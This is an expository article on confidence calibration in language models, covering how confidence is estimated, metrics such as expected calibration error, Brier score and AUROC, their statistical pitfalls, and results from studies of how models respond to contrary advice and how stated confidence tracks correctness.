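# Confidence calibration in language models: overconfidence, choice-supportive bias and the response to contrary advice

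## What it means for a language model to be confident

Confidence calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its confidence in an answer is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is good, a user knows which answers to check, and a program can pass the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers can obtain this estimate in several ways. The results can differ between methods, and they change with the rest of the conversation.

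Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model that Google publishes for anyone to run, for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, with 16.8 and 25.3 as the options. Gemma chose 25.3. A second message repeated this answer, reported that another language model with 70% accuracy on such questions had chosen 16.8, and asked for a final choice. The experimenters had made up the other model and its advice. They ran 2,000 questions of this kind and varied the adviser's supposed accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. Gemma dropped its first answer in 39% of the cases in which the advice contradicted it. It never switched when the experimenters hid the advice and showed only its own answer, so that the message contained nothing new, but it switched 85% of the time when they hid its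 answer and showed only the contrary advice.

Changing an answer is not in itself a fault. The wrong option in these questions is 50% above or below the right one, so the correct latitude is 16.8 and the advice would have helped. Oddly, the same model seems to hold firmly to its answer when a message merely repeats it, but to change it easily when another source disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to two opposing biases. One is a choice-supportive bias, which raises the model's confidence in an answer when its own choice is visible. The other is an excessive response to contrary advice. Calling either response excessive requires a way to measure confidence and a standard for what it should be.

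### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

Suppose that after the words "My answer is:" the logit for "b" is 4.0, the logit for "a" is 1.8, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Then the probability of "b" is exp(4.0) / (exp(4.0) + exp(1.8)), or about 0.90. This probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

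The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. In the example, the answer would be "b" about nine times in ten. Many systems also have a temperature setting, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 would turn the 90% in the example into 75%, and a temperature close to 0 would make "b" practically certain. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the options.

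The logits result from two phases of training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next, over an enormous body of text. This objective rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the text. If half of the texts that begin a certain way continue with one word and half with another, the model does best by giving each word 50%. But these are probabilities of text, so a popular misconception can also be a likely continuation.

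Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check of the final answer. Automatic checks are common for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that such an objective encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching the relative frequencies of possible answers. For example, if a model cannot tell apart a group of two-option questions, "b" is right for 60% of them, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, then choosing "b" 60% of the time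 earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per question, while always choosing "b" earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "b" towards 1, although 0.6 better matches how often "b" is right.

### Four ways of obtaining a confidence

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) groups the methods for estimating confidence that require no extra training into four families, based on what they use: the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's own assessment of its answer, agreement among repeated samples, and the confidence the model states in words.

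Token-probability confidence, the most direct of these, is the softmax probability the model gives an answer at the position where the answer appears. The method works best when every possible answer is a single token, which is why so many experiments use lettered options. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ask who was the first president of the United States, list Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson as (A), (B) and (C), and take the probability of each letter. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in the latitude questions the same way. The method requires the logits, or at least the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax outputs), of the answer tokens.

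Token probability is much harder to interpret as confidence when the model has no listed options to choose from, because a free-form answer spreads its probability over many wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". The probability that the model names Paris is 0.9, although the token probability of the answer "Paris" is only 0.5.

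Length also distorts the figure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a sentence of twenty tokens at 95% each has a probability of about 36%, even if its content is correct. Some researchers cancel the effect of length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues remark that this has little theoretical justification, despite some practical success. It is also unclear what event the resulting number is the probability of. Questions with several correct answers add another complication. A model asked to name a prime number below ten might divide its probability among four answers, all of them right.

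Kadavath and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by asking a second question. After the model proposes an answer, they put the question and the answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is true or false. The probability of the "True" token is the measure of confidence, which they call P(True). In the version used in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), "True" is option A, and the experimenters request the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and convert the one for "A" into an ordinary probability. The method can be applied to any answer that fits in a prompt, including a paragraph or a computer program, because the judgment is always a single token. It still requires token probabilities, or many repetitions of the true-or-false question to estimate them. The result is also a judgment about a piece of text, and in Kadavath and colleagues' set-up the model cannot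 distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied.

Self-consistency measures confidence by how often repeated samples agree, so it needs only the text of the answers. If seven of ten samples give the same answer to a question, the confidence is 0.7. Tian and colleagues used ten samples this way to estimate the probabilities that closed models did not reveal. Differently worded answers can be grouped by meaning if there is a rule for when two answers are the same. The rule is trivial for numbers. For sentences, Kuhn and colleagues used a second, smaller model to check whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. It is not obvious what the rule would be for an essay. Ten samples also give a coarse scale, on which true probabilities of 0.97 and 0.92 will often look the same, and they require generating ten answers instead of one. Agreement also doesn't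 show that an answer is correct, since a model that repeats the same misconception every time scores 1.0.

Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a prompt that repeats the question and the model's answer and requests a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Tian and colleagues tried some variants in which the model gave its answer and the probability in one response, and others in which it gave the probability in a second turn. They also let the model choose from phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted these into numbers using a survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase suggested to them. Stated confidence can be used with any kind of answer and any model that can follow the instruction.

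When a model states its confidence as "90", it samples that text from a softmax over possible next tokens, like the rest of its answer. Even if the model gave option "b" a probability of 0.90 a moment earlier, nothing in this process forces the stated number to match, and asking again may produce "85".

### Which of these a user can apply

The choice of method for estimating a model's confidence often depends on what access the user has to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods and classes 16 of them as white-box because they need internal states such as logits. In its scheme, these methods require an open model that the user can run. The other 11 use only the model's output. The division is not strict in practice, since some companies return log-probabilities for models whose weights they keep private. What they return varies by provider and by mode. Anthropic's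 *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, and it lists the two request fields for log-probabilities as "Ignored". In the 2026 OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report getting log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 when they set the reasoning effort to "none". One of them says that other settings produce the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

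The token probability of a reasoning model's answer is hard to interpret, even with full access to the model. The chain of reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the final answer begins. The answer token may then have a probability close to 1 because it restates that conclusion, and this probability reflects little of the doubt expressed earlier in the reasoning.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, calls verbal confidence the only measure available for many widely deployed models, with or without reasoning. Anyone who can send the same question again can also use repeated sampling, but the price and waiting time add up because each sample from a reasoning model includes a full chain of reasoning and Anthropic's compatibility layer returns exactly one answer per request. Asking for a number is often the only practical way to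 get a confidence for a single answer from a closed model, so it is important to know how reliable that number is.

### Calibration and discrimination

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, state the formal condition. Let $C$ be the confidence in an answer and let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

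$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that occurs. Among the answers with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. This is a property of a collection of answers. A single wrong answer at 80% does not count against the model, because one in five such answers ought to be wrong.

Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her colleague says 60% before every rainy day and 50% before every dry one. He is badly calibrated, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict the weather without error. His forecasts have perfect discrimination. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or in this case rainy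 days from dry ones, whatever its absolute level. If a third forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, she is calibrated and also tells the days apart fairly well.

Relabelling the second forecaster's 60% as 100% and 50% as 0% fixes the forecasts. No relabelling helps the first forecaster, because her forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. The same is true of a language model that attaches 95% confidence to everything it writes. A single score can also mislead, because the first forecaster would get a perfect score on expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration.

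### Overconfidence and underconfidence

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds what is warranted, and underconfident when it falls short. Warranted confidence is usually judged by accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to a set of answers and 70% of them are correct, it is overconfident on that set by 20 percentage points. Whether a model counts as overconfident also depends on which questions are included. Suppose a model assigns 75% confidence to every answer, and is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but underconfident on the easy questions alone and overconfident on the hard ones alone.

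When new information enters the conversation, a second standard is whether the model's confidence changed as much as that information warranted. A message with the advice masked contains no evidence about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, so confidence in 25.3 should not change, and any rise is overconfidence even if 25.3 is correct. Contrary advice from a source of known accuracy should lower confidence by an amount that can be calculated from probability theory, and a larger fall is underconfidence. Kumaran and colleagues judge Gemma by this second standard. Because it is only as reliable as the model's initial confidence, they calibrated that confidence against the model's actual accuracy before measuring how advice changed it.

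## How miscalibration is measured

A finite set of answers cannot show exactly whether a model is perfectly calibrated, because a confidence such as 0.8137 may occur only once, and a single answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

### Expected calibration error

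To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts $N$ answers by confidence into $M$ groups, called bins. Most researchers use ten or fifteen bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, which holds $|B_m|$ answers, let $\text{conf}(B_m)$ be the average confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction correct. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

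Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

With ten bins of width 0.1, each row of the table falls in its own bin. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the model's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the total comes from the answers given with 0.95 confidence.

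A reliability diagram shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated. It plots accuracy against confidence, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. In the example, the point for 0.55 is just above the diagonal, at 0.60. The point for 0.75 is also at 0.60, which is below the diagonal, and the point for 0.95 is far below it, at 0.70. Accuracy rises by only 10 percentage points while confidence rises by 40. The ECE is the average vertical distance from these points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point, so a diagram that omits those numbers can be misleading about the ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the method to meteorology. In 1920 a forecaster named Hallenbeck published a table of six months of rain forecasts, which listed, for example, how often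 it had rained on days given a 10% to 20% chance.

### Why a low ECE is not enough

Now suppose the model gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.66, its overall accuracy. They all fall into one bin with a gap of zero, so the ECE drops from 0.20 to 0. But these confidences are as uninformative as forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence stated before and after reasoning, reports two other scores alongside ECE.

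*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when most answers are right, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right 96% of the time and always states 98% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, even though it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its errors.

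AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The 66 correct and 34 wrong answers in the example form 2,244 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 744 pairs, and 996 are ties, so the AUROC is (744 + 498) / 2,244, or about 0.55. With a constant confidence of 0.66, every pair ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The original confidences were therefore only slightly better than a constant at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, so it would still be 0.55 if the three levels were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

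The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum and a right one adds only 0.0025, so the 18 wrong answers at 0.95 account for about 61% of the total in the example. The score is about 0.267 for the original confidences and 0.224 for the constant 0.66. The constant does better because the original confidences, in exchange for their errors in level, provide hardly any discrimination.

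A calculation due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates these effects. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is larger when accuracy varies more between bins, and uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. For the original confidences the sum is 0.0445 − 0.0024 + 0.2244 = 0.2665. The constant has no reliability error and no resolution, leaving 0.2244. A good correction of the confidences could remove the 0.0445, but the resolution would still be tiny.

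Methods with similar ECEs can differ greatly in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence stated by the model, estimated from its behaviour across samples, and taken from inside it. The three methods had ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, and the difference between the best and the worst was not statistically significant. But the sampling method had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ECEs come from partly different sets of questions, so even a larger difference would be a poor basis for ranking the methods.

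### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually considers correct. Say the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right and it reports $p$. Its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the score is lowest when $p = q$. This result depends on squaring the difference. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.70 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do best by always reporting certainty.

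Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare because the uncertainty term varies with accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random guesser as its baseline. On four-option questions, the guesser is right 25% of the time, reports 25% confidence and gets a Brier score of 0.1875. This is better than the score of the model in either version of the 100-answer example, even though that model is right 66% of the time, because outcomes are harder to predict the closer accuracy is to 50%.

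In extreme cases, ECE and the Brier score can even give opposite results. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Meta's LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE on Chinese questions, at 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, at 0.196. The paper attributes the disagreement to a collapse in the model's ability to answer in Chinese. For example, a model that gives 0.42 confidence to answers that are all wrong has an ECE of 0.42 but a Brier score of only 0.18. The paper advises against interpreting either score when accuracy is at or below chance.

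### The direction of the error

ECE treats a gap of 0.25 the same way whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, remove the absolute value to obtain a signed score:

$$\text{MCS} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. In the example, the score is 0.15 + 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.19. The bins don't affect the score, because the sum always equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, here 0.85 − 0.66. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compute this difference directly and call it the calibration gap.

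A model can have a signed score of zero and still be badly calibrated if it is overconfident on half of its answers and equally underconfident on the other half. When the signed score and ECE are almost equal, as with 0.19 and 0.20, nearly all the miscalibration is in one direction. Ao and colleagues developed their score after noticing that research concentrated on overconfidence. They found that many recent image classifiers were underconfident, and that standard corrections often lowered confidence too far.

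Kumaran and colleagues adapt the score to measure how Gemma's confidence responds to advice. They replace accuracy in the formula with the confidence of an ideal observer, which starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the ideal observer's confidence in the first answer is 0.60 and the model's is 0.35, the model is underconfident by 0.25, even if that answer is wrong. Their printed formula subtracts the model's confidence from the ideal observer's, so a positive value means underconfidence, the opposite of Ao and colleagues' convention.

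### How bins distort the result

Unlike the signed score, ECE depends on the bins. The 100-answer example has an ECE of 0.20 with ten bins but 0.19 with two, because all three confidence levels then fall into the upper bin and the underconfidence at 0.55 offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. The effect can be much larger. If a model gives 50 answers at 0.82, of which 46 are correct, and 50 at 0.88, of which 39 are correct, it is underconfident by 10 points on the first group and overconfident by 10 on the second. But in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero.

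Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, given unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that, for any bins and any model with continuous confidences, one can construct data on which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment with an image classifier, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

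ECE is particularly sensitive to bin boundaries when it is calculated from stated confidence, because models use a few round numbers over and over. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found that its ECE differed by up to about 13% (in relative terms) between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the stated confidences were values such as 90%, 95% and 100%. The values 95% and 100% share a bin when there are 10 bins, but can fall into separate ones when there are 20. ECE also depends on which bin includes a value exactly on a boundary. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* puts a confidence of 90% in the bin below, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) would put it in the bin above.

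Some conclusions hold across different numbers of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed ECE with 5 to 25 bins for LLaMA-3 and Aya, another open model. With 10 bins or more, LLaMA-3's error outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and both models remained worse calibrated in other languages than in English. A gap of that size holds under any reasonable binning, but a difference of one or two points between methods may not.

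### Why small samples exaggerate the error

Unlike cancellation, chance raises ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers 0.8 confidence will get eight right on average, but often seven or nine. Either result counts as an error of 0.1, and because ECE ignores the sign, these errors do not average out over repeated tests. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.10 for ten answers and about 0.01 for a thousand.

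In the 100-answer example, the row at 0.55 has only ten answers, so its accuracy must be a multiple of 0.1 and its gap must be at least 0.05. That row is therefore no evidence of underconfidence. If the model were perfectly calibrated and used the same confidences equally often, its ECE on 100 answers would still average about 0.045. The observed ECE of 0.20 is far too large to be due to chance, but an ECE of 0.05 on a test of this size would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

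Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating confidences that resembled those of real image classifiers. They knew the true calibration error in each simulation, so they could compare the estimate with it. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a simpler simulation, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 answers they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

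Wider bins let more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, while narrower bins contain fewer answers and so give noisier estimates. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

### Repairs to the estimate

The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers. On four-option questions, the most probable option has a probability of at least 0.25, so the two lowest of ten equal-width bins are always empty and most answers may fall in the highest. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore sorts 1,000 answers into 11 equal-mass bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones.

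These bins work well for token probabilities, which seldom repeat exactly, but less well for stated confidence. Dividing the example into five bins of 20 would split the 60 answers at 0.95 arbitrarily among three bins. It is better to give each stated value its own bin, which also prevents errors at different values from cancelling out. Kumar and colleagues show that calibration error can be measured from data when a model has a limited set of confidence values, but that measuring it for continuous confidences requires further assumptions.

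Roelofs and colleagues also propose ECE-sweep, a way to choose the number of bins. It starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They assume that a model's accuracy should not decrease as its confidence increases, so a dip is probably noise. They tested it by choosing between three correction methods for ten image classifiers. ECE-sweep led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, and ordinary ECE did in three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for language models. However, Roelofs and colleagues justify the assumption for classifiers trained to predict correct labels, and it is not guaranteed to hold for a language model's stated confidence.

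Another approach keeps the bins and subtracts the error expected from chance. Kumar and colleagues analyse an estimator of the squared calibration error, originally from meteorology:

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

The subtracted fraction estimates how much a bin's accuracy varies by chance. In the example, the correction reduces the squared error from 0.0445 to 0.0372, and its square root from 0.211 to 0.193. The bracket for the ten answers at 0.55 becomes negative because the gap there is smaller than chance alone would produce. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. The correction does not address cancellation inside a bin. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues,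 it worked better than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models, but ECE-sweep worked better for realistic ones.

Smooth ECE does not use bins, which are one reason ECE behaves erratically. ECE can also change sharply when a model's confidences change only slightly. A model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If its confidence moves to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes judging calibration measures against the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In this example that distance is tiny, because moving each confidence by 0.001 restores calibration.

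Błasiok and Nakkiran designed smooth ECE to follow this distance. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, they average the differences between outcome and confidence over nearby answers, giving more weight to closer ones, and then add up the absolute values:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(z_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, adjusted at the ends of the scale. By design, errors at nearly equal confidences cancel, so the score in the example above is about 0.02 instead of 0.499. The method finds the value of $\sigma$ that equals the resulting score, so the user doesn't choose the width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a different score with the same name smooths the outcomes instead of the differences and uses a fixed width of 0.01, so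 a report should say which score it used.

Calibration error is a poor target on its own. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a predictor that always reports the same uninformative probability can score better than one that reports the exact probabilities, and that smoother measures have the same weakness. For instance, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 50. If it reports those probabilities, its expected ECE is about 0.04 because of random variation in the outcomes. If it reports 0.7 for every question, its expected ECE is about 0.03, because all the questions fall into one large bin, where more of the random variation averages out. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared form of the binned error removes this incentive to misreport probabilities,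 provided that the bins do not depend on the outcomes.

### Scoring one option or all of them

Two papers may use the same formula and bins but score different probabilities. Most score only the probability of the answer the model chose, while others score the probability of every option. Kumar and colleagues use a medical example to explain why the other options matter. If a system assigns 50% to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer, the 10% should be reliable too.

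Scoring every option instead of only the one the model chose can change the scores a lot. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to its chosen option and 0.1 to each of three others, and its choice is right 60% of the time. Scoring only the chosen option gives an ECE of 0.10. The others are each right 13.3% of the time on average, a gap of 0.033, so scoring all four lowers the ECE to 0.05. The Brier score also falls, from 0.25 to 0.15, although the model's predictions are the same.

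When a model states its confidence in each option separately, the effect can reverse, because the numbers need not sum to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models about all four options of each MMLU question in turn. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.71 when it stated percentages. It answers 58% of these questions correctly, so complete certainty about every chosen answer would have given an ECE of only 0.42. The measured ECE was higher because three of every four options were wrong and the model stated high confidence in most of them.

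### Which scores to read together

An evaluation of calibration should report accuracy, ECE, the signed gap, the Brier score and AUROC, all computed on the same answers. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE, smooth ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Alongside the ECE, an evaluation should give the number of answers, the binning rule and an interval for sampling error. A reliability diagram should show how many answers each point represents.

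The most important score depends on how someone will use the confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. That is true for a program that accepts any answer with confidence above 90%, since the number itself must be right. But a team that checks the least certain tenth of a model's answers needs only the ranking.

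For Gemma 3 12B on the latitude questions, Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.09, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.88 after correcting the model's confidence. The AUROC means that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. The ECE means that its confidence still differs from its accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points, but without the signed gap we can't tell from these three numbers whether the model is still overconfident or has become underconfident.

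## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

The scores for Gemma come from token probabilities, but users of closed models often have only a stated confidence number. In tests from 2025 and 2026, stated confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was often far from the model's actual accuracy. It tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

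### A benchmark for stated confidence

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on Confidence Bench, a private set of 200 four-option questions. Fifty are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Fifty are calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The prompt asks for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means a random guess.

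Each model answered every question three times. The table shows the three models with the best Brier scores, the five with the worst, and a human volunteer. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the Brier score each would have had by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
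| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
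| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The ranking is weak evidence that a more accurate model can be less well calibrated, because the two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and vary by about 0.01 between runs. The last column is stronger evidence. Gemini's score is 0.040 better than it would have been if the model had stated the same confidence on every question, and Claude's is 0.079 better. Claude got more questions wrong, but its stated confidence was more useful for telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

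Five models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, though that baseline is hard for models of middling accuracy to beat. Of these, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than they would have by always stating their own average accuracy as their confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right. A user who knew its average accuracy would have done better to rely on that than on its stated confidence.

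Calibration improved with each release of Anthropic's larger models. The Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, and the smaller Sonnet models improved similarly. Google's Flash-Lite, however, did worse than the company's previous generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. With only three runs each, the last two scores are indistinguishable. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2026.

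The volunteer had the lowest ECE and gained the most over a constant confidence. But this was one person, with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The unknowable questions, a quarter of the test, probably also make a good score easier, since noticing that they are unanswerable is enough to separate them from the rest. The stronger models did notice, and were even underconfident on these questions, stating 25% but guessing right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

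### Confidence responds too little to difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with most of the analysis fixed in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on some sets and underconfident on others. The figures below are averages calculated from the results for each of the 11 models.

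| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |

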